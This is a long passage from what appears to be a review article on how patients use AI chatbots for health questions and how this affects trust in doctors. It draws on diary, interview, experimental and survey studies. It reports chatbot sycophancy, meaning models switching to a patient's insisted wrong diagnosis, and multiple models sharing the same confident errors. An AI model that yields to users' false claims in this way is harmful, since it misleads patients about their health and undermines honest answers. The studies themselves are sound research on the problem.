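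Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in seven recent chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which all failed the same 11 of 32 medical cases. If each had failed independently at the average rate of 79%, all seven would have failed together on only about six cases. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the chatbots chose the same wrong option. These cases were mostly orthopaedic, nearly all involved X-rays or scans, and doctors had picked them as likely to cause trouble. The chatbots could share far fewer errors on everyday questions.

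The overlap may also depend on the subject of the question. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes from simulated consultations and tested whether two other models would repeat them. At least one model repeated 74% of the mistakes about patient safety and urgency, but only 3% of those about lifestyle. Both figures probably overstate ordinary overlap, because the researchers made a scenario harder if neither model failed it at first, and another AI model judged the answers. If the gap holds for patients' own questions, a second chatbot would catch a missed danger sign less often than bad advice about diet, even though the missed sign matters more.

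Getting more AI answers doesn't solve the problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each of many medical exam questions. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions in three test sets, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. When given written evidence against the agreed answer, the models changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A patient who pastes in a reputable page that contradicts a chatbot may therefore learn something from the reply, but the models in the study kept most of their wrong answers.

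Cao and colleagues suggest that future health chatbots could consist of several AI agents that check one another, so that patients have to check less. This would help less if the agents made the same errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that when groups of three models made dangerous errors, all three often made the same one, and with high confidence.

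A patient who checks one chatbot's answer with another can also bias the second by mentioning the first answer, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested it with 1,391 medical cases and nine models. After each model had given its diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted three times on a different, wrong one without adding any new symptoms. In some conversations the patient claimed that other AI systems had suggested it. Across all conversations in which the patient named a wrong diagnosis, the models switched to it 23% of the time on average, and 32% of the time when it was a close alternative to the right one. The two models from popular free chatbots switched to close alternatives less often, 11% and 16% of the time. P23 would therefore have got a more independent opinion by describing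 her symptoms afresh to each chatbot than by asking the second whether the first was right.

### How independent the doctor's opinion is

A doctor is usually a better check than a second chatbot, because doctors can examine the patient and order tests, and their errors tend to have different causes from a chatbot's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis of how the errors of clinicians and AI models overlap, notes that doctors err more when they are tired or burnt out, and that they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A model's accuracy can change when it is given the same facts in a different order. The two kinds of error still overlap somewhat, since models learn from medical writing and may pick up doctors' mistaken habits of thought.

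In the diaries, the patient herself was a more direct link between the chatbot and the doctor. P13's doctor could test the suspicion she had formed with a chatbot by looking in her ear. With dizziness or stomach pain, there may be little to see, and the doctor has to rely much more on what the patient reports. If a chatbot has skewed her account, the doctor may reach the chatbot's wrong conclusion, and the patient will take this as confirmation.

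The doctor's opinion can also influence the chatbot's answers. A patient who goes back to the chatbot after a visit will usually mention what the doctor said, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may then agree with the doctor. This would make agreement between chatbot and doctor look more common and more reassuring than it should. Manoranjan and colleagues tested patients' own mistaken beliefs rather than doctors' diagnoses, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison is fairest when the patient asks the chatbot before the visit, keeps its answer, and describes her symptoms to the doctor in her own words.

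### "Fragile agency" and misplaced calm

Cao and colleagues argue that chatbots give patients a *fragile agency*. A patient gains the confidence to make decisions, including whether to challenge her doctor, but she lacks the medical expertise to properly evaluate the information that the chatbot has made easier to get. She also takes on more responsibility for her treatment than she may realize. They also warn of *misplaced calm*, in which a gentle and thorough explanation reassures someone whose symptom needs urgent attention.

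Both risks are plausible, but the study didn't measure either, since nobody checked the chatbots' answers for accuracy. Cao and colleagues also don't describe anyone being physically harmed by following a chatbot. That is only mildly reassuring, because even if a harm affected one patient in ten over a month, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 25 participants experienced it.

P18 acted on a chatbot's claim that she couldn't evaluate, but she then told her doctor about her plan, which gave the doctor a chance to object. Telling a doctor in this way can make a patient's agency less fragile. If P18 had skipped the remaining sessions without mentioning it, her decision would have rested on the chatbot alone.

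P06's 19th diary entry is the closest the published extracts come to showing misplaced calm. She wrote that she always felt dizzy and that the dizziness often made her anxious. That day a chatbot had suggested low blood pressure as a possible cause and explained why it happens, how to relieve it, what effects it might have and when to seek care. She felt respected and reassured. She doesn't say in the extract whether she measured her blood pressure, so it's unclear whether she had good reason to feel calmer. If her blood pressure was normal, her dizziness was still unexplained and she was now less worried about it.

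Comfort can also lead people to see a doctor sooner. P04, who had menstrual problems, feared that doctors would assume she had behaved recklessly. After talking to Doubao, she felt encouraged and went for a check-up. To find out which effect is more common, researchers would need to know what patients did after a reassuring answer and what was wrong with them.

*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, warns that a chatbot that is always available and agreeable can encourage people to keep seeking reassurance and checking their symptoms. P02 asked about her recovery every day, which may have been sensible caution or part of such a cycle. The diaries are poor evidence for telling the two apart, because participants earned money for each day they consulted the chatbot.

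Cao and colleagues could still answer some of these questions. Clinicians could review the conversations that participants attached to their entries, judge which answers were wrong, and compare those answers with what each participant reported doing next. That would give a rough over-reliance rate, although the diaries may not always record whether participants followed the advice.

Cao and colleagues also claim that participants with lower AI literacy were more likely to trust chatbots too much, while those with higher literacy stayed alert to errors. The evidence for this is thin. Participants rated their own skill and understanding, and their scores averaged 5.8 out of 7, ranging only from 4.8 to 6.6. Even the lowest score was above the middle of the scale, so the claim compares people who felt fairly competent with people who felt very competent. P08 fits the claim, as she had the lowest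 score and wrote the warmest entry. But the four participants whose complaints appear above (P05, P13, P20 and P23) averaged 5.6, slightly below the group average. And without knowing which answers were wrong, the researchers can't tell whether participants trusted the chatbots too much.

### What memory may change

P20's complaint about forgetting may soon be out of date, because many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations and some can use data from other apps. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design that stores facts about the user and short, dated summaries of recent chats. On Day 10, a chatbot with such a memory could have a record that a patient saw a doctor on Day 4. Cao and colleagues would like future systems to also include the main points of clinicians' advice, if the patient agrees.

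A chatbot's memory of its user may matter less for trust than P20's complaint suggests. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with no information about them, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a survey. Closeness and perceived competence rose at about the same rate in all three groups. In a final task about uses for a household object, people whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, which isn't a mistake in itself.

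People may feel better understood without getting better advice. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, 62% of people whose chatbot remembered data from their bodies often felt understood, compared with 39% of those whose chatbot remembered only conversations. The groups differed in other ways too, so memory may not explain the whole gap. But both groups rated the chatbot's recommendations about the same, and most people in each found them generic or repetitive. In *GROW* (2026), students' trust in an AI coach grew when it followed up on their goals and broke down when it seemed robotic or inattentive.

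A chatbot also has to use what it remembers at the right time. Min and colleagues simulated long conversations between a chatbot with memory and people who went through a mental health crisis. The chatbot often gave longer-term advice before the person was ready. After an anxiety crisis, it also tended to keep giving short-term advice when the person was ready to move on, and it frequently failed to follow up. P13 made a similar complaint on Day 10, when she said a chatbot kept sending her back to a doctor. The people in the study were simulated and had mental health problems, so the results may not carry over to someone with a damaged eardrum.

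Memory can make a chatbot's errors harder to catch for patients who check its answers. P20 noticed that one day's advice contradicted the previous day's, and this was among the few complaints in the diaries that pointed to a possible medical error. A chatbot that remembers yesterday's wrong answer may repeat it today, so the patient would not see the contradiction that could have warned her. Likewise, if it has read her doctor's notes, its agreement with the doctor counts for less as a second opinion. To get a more independent answer, she would have to turn the memory off and leave out what the doctor said.

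## Interviews with patients about chatbots and their doctors

The diaries covered 25 people in detail, nearly all young women in China. Researchers can interview people with other illnesses in other countries, but they depend on what patients remember and are willing to say about their doctors.

For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults in China between August 2025 and January 2026, then surveyed 546. They recruited the interviewees through the social platforms Xiaohongshu and WeChat. They chose volunteers who differed in age, sex, complaint and how often they used chatbots, but 43 of the 48 were aged 30 or under. Half were men. Each interviewee had to be able to describe a particular occasion when they had asked a chatbot about a health problem.

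*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) covers older and more seriously ill patients. In July 2026 the researchers interviewed 20 people at an oncology clinic in Antalya, Turkey. All had been diagnosed with cancer in the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. They were between 34 and 79, with an average age of 52. Twelve had breast cancer, and 14 had early-stage disease.

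The study used descriptive phenomenology, which looks for what people's accounts of an experience have in common. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and settled their differences by going back to the text. Later, 12 of the patients confirmed that the summary matched their experience. However, the interviewer was an oncologist who helped care for some of the patients, so patients may have hesitated to criticize doctors in the interviews.

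### Before a diagnosis

Ding and Wang's interviewees mostly turned to a chatbot when a symptom bothered them but didn't seem bad enough for a hospital. Typical symptoms were a skin irritation, an upset stomach or a low fever. The interviewees often used the chatbot at night or when they were alone. Some couldn't easily get time off work, and others wanted to avoid the queues, the cost or an embarrassing conversation. They asked the chatbot how serious the symptom was, which department treated it, and what they could do in the meantime.

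Interviewees said the chatbot's answers helped some people by calming them and others by alarming them. People who tended to worry said that web searches led them to the worst possibilities, while the chatbot gave them a better sense of proportion. People who tended to put off seeing a doctor said it prompted them to act. One had assumed a problem would go away until a chatbot advised treatment at a major hospital without delay.

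Ding and Wang call this *calibrated illness appraisal*. The name is misleading if "calibrated" means what it does in "calibrated trust", because no clinician checked whether the people who calmed down were right to do so. The interviews recorded people's sense that they had judged their symptoms sensibly, and people who were wrongly reassured would have that sense too.

For the cancer patients in Antalya, the hardest wait was often between a test result and the appointment to discuss it. Results appeared in the hospital's online system before the appointment, so patients took screenshots and asked a chatbot to explain them. A 42-year-old woman uploaded her biopsy report and learned from the reply that she had breast cancer. Another 42-year-old woman couldn't sleep until morning after reading a chatbot's answer. Her doctor's explanation comforted her, and she stopped asking ChatGPT or Google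 about illness.

Other patients felt relieved by the chatbot's explanation, but only provisionally until they had heard from the doctor. Alemdar and colleagues suggest shortening the wait to hear from the doctor, or adding a note to the online results saying that they aren't enough for a diagnosis. A note might not help much, since a patient who has just opened a biopsy report is unlikely to wait a week to read it.

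### In the consulting room

Several of Ding and Wang's interviewees said that preparing with a chatbot made them less passive with doctors. One used to think of questions only after leaving the hospital, and now brought a list.

In the most detailed example, a person with recurrent periodontitis, a gum disease, got a toothache late one night. A chatbot suggested that irrigation, or rinsing out the infected area, might bring relief and could be an alternative to medication or extraction. The next day the dentist recommended taking the tooth out. The patient was afraid of this and asked to try irrigation first. The dentist agreed that it could help and did it. The dentist needed to know about the patient's fear, and without the chatbot the patient might have had no alternative to propose. Ding and Wang don't report what happened to the tooth, so it's unclear whether irrigation was the better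 treatment or only postponed the extraction.

Many interviewees presented a chatbot's questions and suggestions to their doctors as their own. One feared that the doctor would take chatbot use as a sign of mistrust and treat them differently. Those who told their doctors generally said that the doctors responded constructively and gave fuller explanations. Ding and Wang infer that patients expect more resistance than doctors show. But patients are more likely to tell a doctor who seems open to chatbot use, so these good responses may not be typical.

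One patient in Antalya said his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Another patient's doctor was positive and mentioned using such tools himself. When a patient doesn't mention using a chatbot, the doctor can't correct its mistakes directly.

### Agreement, disagreement and whom to trust

Most of Ding and Wang's interviewees said that chatbots had strengthened their trust in doctors, or at least not weakened it. They gave two main reasons. The first was that the chatbot's answers agreed with the doctor's. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but the chatbot and the doctor both suggested that recent meals were a more likely cause. This agreement made the participant accept the diagnosis more readily and trust the doctor more. The second reason was that chatbots helped patients understand their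 doctors' decisions. Doctors had little time to explain, but patients could use a chatbot afterwards to learn why a doctor might have ordered a test or chosen a medicine. This made some patients less suspicious that the doctor was overprescribing.

In Antalya, agreement with the doctor also raised trust in the chatbot. A 34-year-old woman with breast cancer said she had no idea at first whether its answers were true. After a few appointments at which her doctor generally said the same things, she trusted it more and used it more often, though she still trusted her doctor more. Her account is rare because it describes one person's trust growing and gives a reason, although she was recalling it later. Patients trusted chatbots less when the answers conflicted with the doctor's, when the same question got different answers, or when they couldn't tell where the information came from.

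Patients thus judged the doctor and the chatbot by whether the two agreed, as some of the diarists did. If both made the same mistake, the patient would trust both more.

Disagreements between chatbots and doctors in Ding and Wang's interviews were mostly small, about the choice of medicine, the cost or the wording. Patients responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor, and rarely sided with the chatbot outright. The exception Ding and Wang describe in most detail involved shingles, a viral infection that usually causes a painful rash. A chatbot suggested that a participant's radiating pain could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and also recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause radiating pain, and no breast disease was found. The participant lost some trust in the first doctor.

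This loss of trust is understandable but perhaps unfair. A doctor who looks for breast disease and finds none hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the examination is meant to rule out something serious. Patients who judge doctors by whether the chatbot guessed better will tend to underrate careful doctors. The participant still went to another doctor for the answer, so the chatbot had damaged their trust in one doctor but hadn't replaced doctors in general.

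### The survey of 546 chatbot users

Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 members of an online panel in China over four days in January 2026 to test whether the same patterns appeared among more people. All had used a chatbot to interpret symptoms and had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months. They were older than the interviewees, mostly between 26 and 50, and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. Two-thirds had a chronic disease.

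Survey respondents rated their trust in sources of health information on a scale from 1 to 5, giving doctors an average of 3.82, chatbots 3.66, family and friends 3.63 and search engines 3.26. The score for chatbots is probably higher than it would be among the general public, since everyone in the survey had chosen to use one.

The main analysis looked for *indirect associations*, in which one thing is linked to another by way of something in between. For example, Ding and Wang expected people who thought highly of a chatbot's answers to feel that they judged their symptoms more sensibly, and these people in turn to take a more active part in consultations. They calculated the association in two steps:

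- Compare two people whose ratings of the chatbot's quality differ by one point. On average, the person with the higher rating scores 0.57 points higher on sensible appraisal of symptoms.
- Compare two people who rate the chatbot equally but differ by one point on appraisal. The one with the higher appraisal score takes part more actively, by 0.35 points on average.

Multiplying the steps gives 0.57 × 0.35 = 0.20, so a one-point difference in the chatbot's rating is associated with a 0.20-point difference in participation through appraisal. There were two routes for trust in physicians, corresponding to the two reasons from the interviews.

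| In-between measure | Outcome | First step | Second step | Product | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible appraisal of symptoms | Participation in visits | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Chatbot and doctor agreed | Trust in physicians | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Chatbot helped in understanding the doctor | Trust in physicians | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

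To get the intervals, Ding and Wang drew 5,000 random samples from their respondents and recalculated the product each time. None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the associations. But the two routes to trust are modest, together coming to 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Another 0.25 points of the link between the chatbot's rating and trust in physicians didn't pass through either route.

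Ding and Wang point out that we can't conclude from these figures that chatbots made anyone trust doctors more. They asked every question on the same occasion, so they couldn't tell whether trust in doctors or a good opinion of chatbots came first. Someone who already trusts her doctor may conclude that a chatbot is good because its answer matches what the doctor told her, which is almost exactly what the woman in Antalya described.

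Ding and Wang publish enough correlations to run the calculation in reverse, with trust in physicians as the starting point and the chatbot's rating as the outcome. The indirect association through agreement and understanding is then about 0.30. This is larger than the original 0.23, but it doesn't make the reverse explanation more likely, because models of this kind fit the data equally well in both directions.

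Both scores could also be higher in people who are trusting by temperament or who tend to agree with questionnaire statements. Either tendency would raise all the scores together, which fits the finding that each of the six main measures was clearly correlated with all the others. Ding and Wang didn't adjust for age, education, chronic illness or anything else that might affect both scores. They also measured understanding by asking people how much the chatbot had improved it, so respondents had to judge cause and effect themselves.

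The questions about agreement are also hard to interpret because the chatbot conversation and the visit only had to fall within the same six months, and didn't have to concern the same illness. A respondent who asked a chatbot about a rash in September and saw a dentist in December could give only a general impression of whether the chatbot and her doctors agreed. The survey didn't ask about particular disagreements either, so it provides little evidence about the situation most likely to damage trust.

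### Trusting a chatbot with one's own story

People with a long illness also use chatbots to explain it to other people. *The Labor of Storytelling* studied this through 90-minute online interviews with 21 adults in the United States who had conditions such as lupus, Crohn's disease and endometriosis. Each participant brought a real situation, such as telling an employer about their illness. They tried a prototype that asked about their experience, listed the points it had taken from their answers, and wrote three versions of their account for a chosen audience.

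Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot to represent them when they could see and correct what it had taken from the conversation. They also liked a panel that listed what each version had left out and why. Most preferred to keep a sentence from one version, change a passage in another and put some of it in their own words, rather than choose between finished texts. One man said that AI writing lost his tone and humour. Another objected strongly when a draft meant for his workplace mentioned certain medicines he had used, which could have harmed him at work even if it was accurate.

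One woman logged her symptoms in ChatGPT on bad days. When a doctor asked how she had been, her first impulse was to say she was fine, but the log showed that her blood pressure had been high for a week. The chatbot's record was more reliable than her memory, and she could check it because she had supplied the facts herself.

One participant felt "really understood and heard" when the prototype condensed what she had told it into a few statements. Patients are the best judges of whether such statements are accurate, but a diagnosis is much harder for them to assess. They may trust a chatbot's diagnosis because it described their experience well, even though a good description doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Trust didn't lead everyone to rely on chatbots in the same way. Some participants described theirs as a mentor or a private friend, while others saw only a tool.

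### How people judged answers while researchers watched

Think-aloud sessions let researchers see how people handle an answer when it appears, without relying on what participants remember later. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, recruited 27 people aged 19 to 80 on the east coast of the United States, mostly through loose acquaintances. In 2024, participants looked up whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, on which the evidence is mixed. They also looked up questions of their own, which ranged from statins and fainting spells to a grandmother's medicines after eye surgery. They used Google first, then ChatGPT, then Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

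Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, gave 15 people, aged 21 to 78, two invented medical cases each, on conditions such as migraine or high blood pressure. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and questioned a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the 15 had never used a chatbot before.

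About half of Wardle and colleagues' participants said they trusted an answer more if it repeated what they had read or heard elsewhere. This is reasonable when the earlier source is good and independent, but people also tend to believe false statements more when they have encountered them before. The order of the tasks probably made familiarity more important than usual, because everyone had just read about the same question on Google before opening ChatGPT.

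Sources were the other main cue. Two-thirds of the participants worried that ChatGPT didn't cite any, and they preferred information from government sites, hospitals and universities. Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly out of date, because ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries now link to sources. Almost two-thirds also wanted a human involved, either themselves or someone who had checked the text. More than a third were concerned about bias. One had noticed that ChatGPT tends not to disagree with people, and so kept questions separate to prevent an early assumption from influencing later answers.

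Ramesh and colleagues' participants relied more on signs in the reply. Six of the 15 looked at the first few lines to see whether the chatbot had understood them, and felt more confident if it repeated the details they had given. Five focused on headings and bold phrases, and four went straight to the summary at the end. Three searched for words such as "doctor" or "blood test", which they took as a cue to act. These habits save time, but apart from the check for misunderstanding they do little to test whether an answer is correct, and even a chatbot that repeats every symptom accurately can draw the wrong conclusion.

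Some people tested the chatbot before they told it anything personal. They began with questions such as "what are migraines?" and continued only if the answer matched what they already knew. It is sensible to test a new source with questions you can already answer, but this test is too easy. Almost any chatbot can define a migraine, and users learn little from a good definition about whether the chatbot would recognize a dangerous headache. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on such a test lacks specificity.

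### When people checked, and what got in the way

Wardle and colleagues' participants said they would check more carefully when the health problem was more serious. How they planned to use the answer also mattered. Fifteen of the 27 were willing to use information from AI tools that they didn't fully trust if it gave them search terms or a direction for further reading. Using a doubtful answer this way carries little risk if the patient does the further reading.

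In Ramesh and colleagues' sessions, five of the 15 participants compared the chatbot's answers with familiar sites such as Mayo Clinic or WebMD. Three asked for references, but the chatbot sometimes gave them research papers they couldn't follow. One participant said this left her less than fully convinced.

Long answers were a common obstacle. Seven participants noticed that the chatbot told them more than they had asked for, such as treatments and warnings when they had asked about causes. They then had trouble finding the answer to their question, let alone checking it. They couldn't tell from the chatbot's confident tone which parts were uncertain. Unfamiliar medical terms put off four of the older participants, who took the terms as a sign that the chatbot had misunderstood.

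Eleven of the 15 participants also found it hard to describe bodily sensations in words the chatbot would interpret correctly. A doctor can press on the sore place or ask what "uncomfortable" means, but these participants had to find the right words themselves. If an answer looked wrong, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made a mistake or they had described the symptom badly. Many rephrased and tried again. Adding a symptom they remembered late rarely changed the chatbot's explanation, so four people started the conversation over.

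A patient who keeps rephrasing her description until the chatbot's answer seems right may stop at one that matches what she already believed, and so miss an error.

### What people say about checking and what they do

In interviews, patients describe themselves as careful. The cancer patients in Antalya usually advised using a chatbot for background information and confirming it with a professional. One of Ramesh and colleagues' 15 participants said he would always double-check with other sources before acting. The 15 also rated themselves highly on a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking, averaging 16 out of 19. They then struggled during the session to decide what to believe and when to stop.

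Researchers observed less thorough checking. Only a third of Ramesh and colleagues' participants compared answers with another site during the session, while most worked with what was in the reply. The figure is very uncertain because only 15 people took part. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The setting could also have raised or lowered the figure, since participants had less reason to check with no illness at stake, but more reason with a researcher watching. The hour-long session also left too little time to ask a doctor, which is the check patients recommend most.

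Wardle and colleagues' sessions are less useful for this comparison. The researchers told participants to search on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa in turn, so comparing sources was part of the task. They also didn't record the screens, and much of the evidence is what participants said they would do at home.

The interviews suggest that patients do not always check chatbot answers with their doctors in daily life. A woman having treatment for breast cancer in Antalya asked a chatbot whether her headaches and diarrhoea were normal side effects because she did not want to keep disturbing her doctor. For these symptoms, she used the chatbot in place of the check with a doctor that patients say is essential. She thought the symptoms were minor, but whether diarrhoea during chemotherapy is minor is a medical question.

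Patients may also check chatbots' answers less over time. Participants in *The Labor of Storytelling* often did most of their testing early, then settled on an idea of what the chatbot could do. That idea may be out of date months later, once the model has changed. People with chronic illness also tended to turn to chatbots during a flare-up or before an important appointment, when they had little energy to check anything, a condition that a think-aloud study with rested volunteers would not reproduce.

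### Whether chatbots strengthen or erode trust in doctors

Ding and Wang conclude that chatbots mostly act as go-betweens that help patients prepare for visits and understand their doctors, and that this supports doctors' standing. Alemdar and colleagues similarly report that comparing chatbots with doctors made patients in their study more aware of what only a doctor could do, such as examine them, notice what they were holding back, and take responsibility for a decision.

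The best evidence that chatbots can erode a doctor's authority comes from the hospital in Sichuan, where Chen and colleagues randomly chose which patients received a chatbot link before their visit. Patients with the link were less satisfied afterwards, found communication with the doctor less smooth, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors also thought these patients less compliant, but found them easier to talk to because they described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better. Doctors therefore noticed the preparation that Ding and Wang's interviewees valued, even though it didn't make patients more satisfied with the visit.

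Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause and effect than Ding and Wang's survey. But several of the estimates are imprecise, and having the link made little difference to whether patients kept appointments, bought their medicines or completed tests. Most patients with the link didn't use it before their visit, so any effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

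The chatbot's advice may explain some of the friction. It added a caution 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics, and 87% of visits by patients without the chatbot ended in a prescription of some kind. A patient who has just read about a medicine's risks has reason to hesitate when a doctor prescribes it. Chen and colleagues note that patients with a medical professional in the family also follow advice less closely, so the hesitation may come from being better informed in general.

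In *When AI Disagrees*, a different team, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), isolated the effect of agreement in a laboratory experiment. They gave 135 people in the United States a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a therapist. At the end, Dr. Alex offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that agreement made the doctor's recommendation more credible, while disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The impression of laziness may also depend on the doctor having asked the AI for help, whereas patients at home consult a chatbot themselves.

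Both views can be right in different places if patients trust their doctors more when a chatbot agrees with them and less when it disagrees. Suppose each agreement adds one point to a patient's trust in her doctor and each disagreement takes away three. Her trust then grows on average only if the chatbot and doctor agree more than 75% of the time. Ding and Wang's interviewees met few serious disagreements, so their trust would tend to rise. In a hospital where doctors prescribe freely, a chatbot that warns against medicines could lower patients' trust in their doctors.

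The studies also measured different things. Ding and Wang asked about confidence in doctors' competence, honesty and goodwill, while Chen and colleagues asked patients in Sichuan about satisfaction and willingness to follow advice. These measures roughly match the distinction between trust and reliance. A patient may think her doctor is skilled and honest and still decide to skip the prescribed antibiotics. Chatbots could therefore make patients less likely to follow a doctor's advice while leaving their trust in the doctor largely intact.

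Opinion surveys are inconclusive. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, a survey of physicians, 25% agreed that generative AI could strengthen their relationship with patients, 31% disagreed and 45% were neutral. Participants in *Attitudes toward the use of ChatGPT to seek oncological information* expected both good and bad effects, and 13 raised concerns about people using ChatGPT without medical advice or losing human contact. These are predictions, and people may react differently when they have a diagnosis and a doctor of their own.

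On present evidence, chatbots probably make some patients less ready to follow a doctor's advice, at least where the two often differ. They plausibly build trust in doctors among patients who find that the two agree, but the evidence for this comes from the recollections of people who chose to use chatbots and from a survey that can't separate cause from effect. There is little sign that patients are abandoning doctors, since even the participant with suspected shingles went to another doctor. Chen and colleagues point out that lower compliance may spare patients unnecessary treatment or lead them to refuse treatment they need, and their trial can't determine which happened more often.

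## Surveys and conversation records: how common use, checking and disclosure are

Surveys can estimate how many patients use a chatbot, check its answers or mention it at an appointment, at least as far as patients remember and are willing to report. Conversation records show what people typed. A few dozen interviews can show how patients weigh a chatbot against a doctor, but not how common these behaviors are.

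### How many people use chatbots for health

The best figures come from the United States, where several organisations have surveyed large samples that represent all adults. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 in February and March. In May, KFF (2026) asked a new sample of 2,480 adults how often they used AI for health information. Gallup and the non-profit West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

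| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October to December 2025 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Did so in the past year, for physical or mental health | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Does so at least once a month | 29% |
| Pew | June 2026 | Uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | about 35% |

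The last figure is calculated from Pew's results. Pew asked its health questions only of chatbot users, who make up 51% of adults. Of the 1,919 users in the sample, 1,306 (68%) chose at least one of the eight reasons, and 68% of 51% is about 35%. This is approximate because the 68% hasn't been weighted to match the population.

Growth in use probably accounts for part of the ten-point gap between the Gallup and Pew surveys. KFF found that monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, or about half a point a month. At that pace, use would have grown by three or four points in the seven months between the two surveys.

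The wording of the questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. Pew listed specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, which may have reminded people of uses they had forgotten, like a quick question about a blood test. Pew also asked whether people ever use chatbots in these ways, whereas KFF's first poll covered only the past year. When YouGov asked Americans a narrower question, where they turn first for health information, a much smaller share (8%) named AI tools.

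People also differ in what they count as using AI. In Gallup's survey, 55% of those who had recently used AI for health said they used AI built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. Others might regard reading the same summary as an ordinary search and say they hadn't used AI. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year, so the share who have read an AI-written answer about health is probably well above a third.

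The polls agree closely about what people use chatbots for. Their published figures look different because Pew gives shares of chatbot users and KFF gives shares of all adults. Multiplying Pew's figures by 51% makes them comparable.

| Purpose | Pew, share of all adults | KFF, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 26% | 27% |
| Test results | 20% | 19% |
| Treatments | 22% | 19% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 15% | 16% |

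Two independent polls suggest that roughly one in six or seven American adults has used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. Their results match partly by luck, since the wording differs and these KFF figures cover only physical health in the past year.

The highest figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which reports that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months. However, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), which had exclusive early access to the report, says the survey was of ChatGPT users. If that is right, the figure applies only to people who already use a chatbot, and it is consistent with the 68% found among chatbot users in Pew's sample.

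### Why people ask, and how helpful they find the answers

In KFF's first poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick information or support. Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable asking in private (36%), and receiving test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%). The wait to discuss results also troubled the cancer patients in Antalya.

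Fewer people cited trouble getting care. Nineteen percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's survey, 32% of people in households earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

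Pew found that 43% of chatbot users said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. This doesn't necessarily mean that their financial motive was much stronger, because a person who can afford a doctor may also like that a chatbot is free.

Gallup's results also support the diaries' finding that patients used chatbots both before and after a visit. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% did so to research before seeing a doctor and 56% to research afterwards, so at least 15% did both. Nutrition and exercise, which nearly all the diarists asked about, were the most common topic (59%), compared with 58% for physical symptoms and 46% for the side effects of medicines.

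Nearly everyone in the Pew survey who uses chatbots for health finds them helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). But the largest group, 48%, called the information only "somewhat" helpful, while 34% called it very helpful and 12% extremely helpful. KFF likewise found that 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

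These ratings are probably higher than they would be among everyone who has tried a chatbot, because people who found the answers useless may have stopped asking and so weren't counted as users. The ratings also measure users' impressions, which can be mistaken. The invented patient with the chest pain would have rated her chatbot as helpful even though she followed wrong answers. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but this excludes any unsafe advice they didn't recognize.

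### Seeing a clinician afterwards

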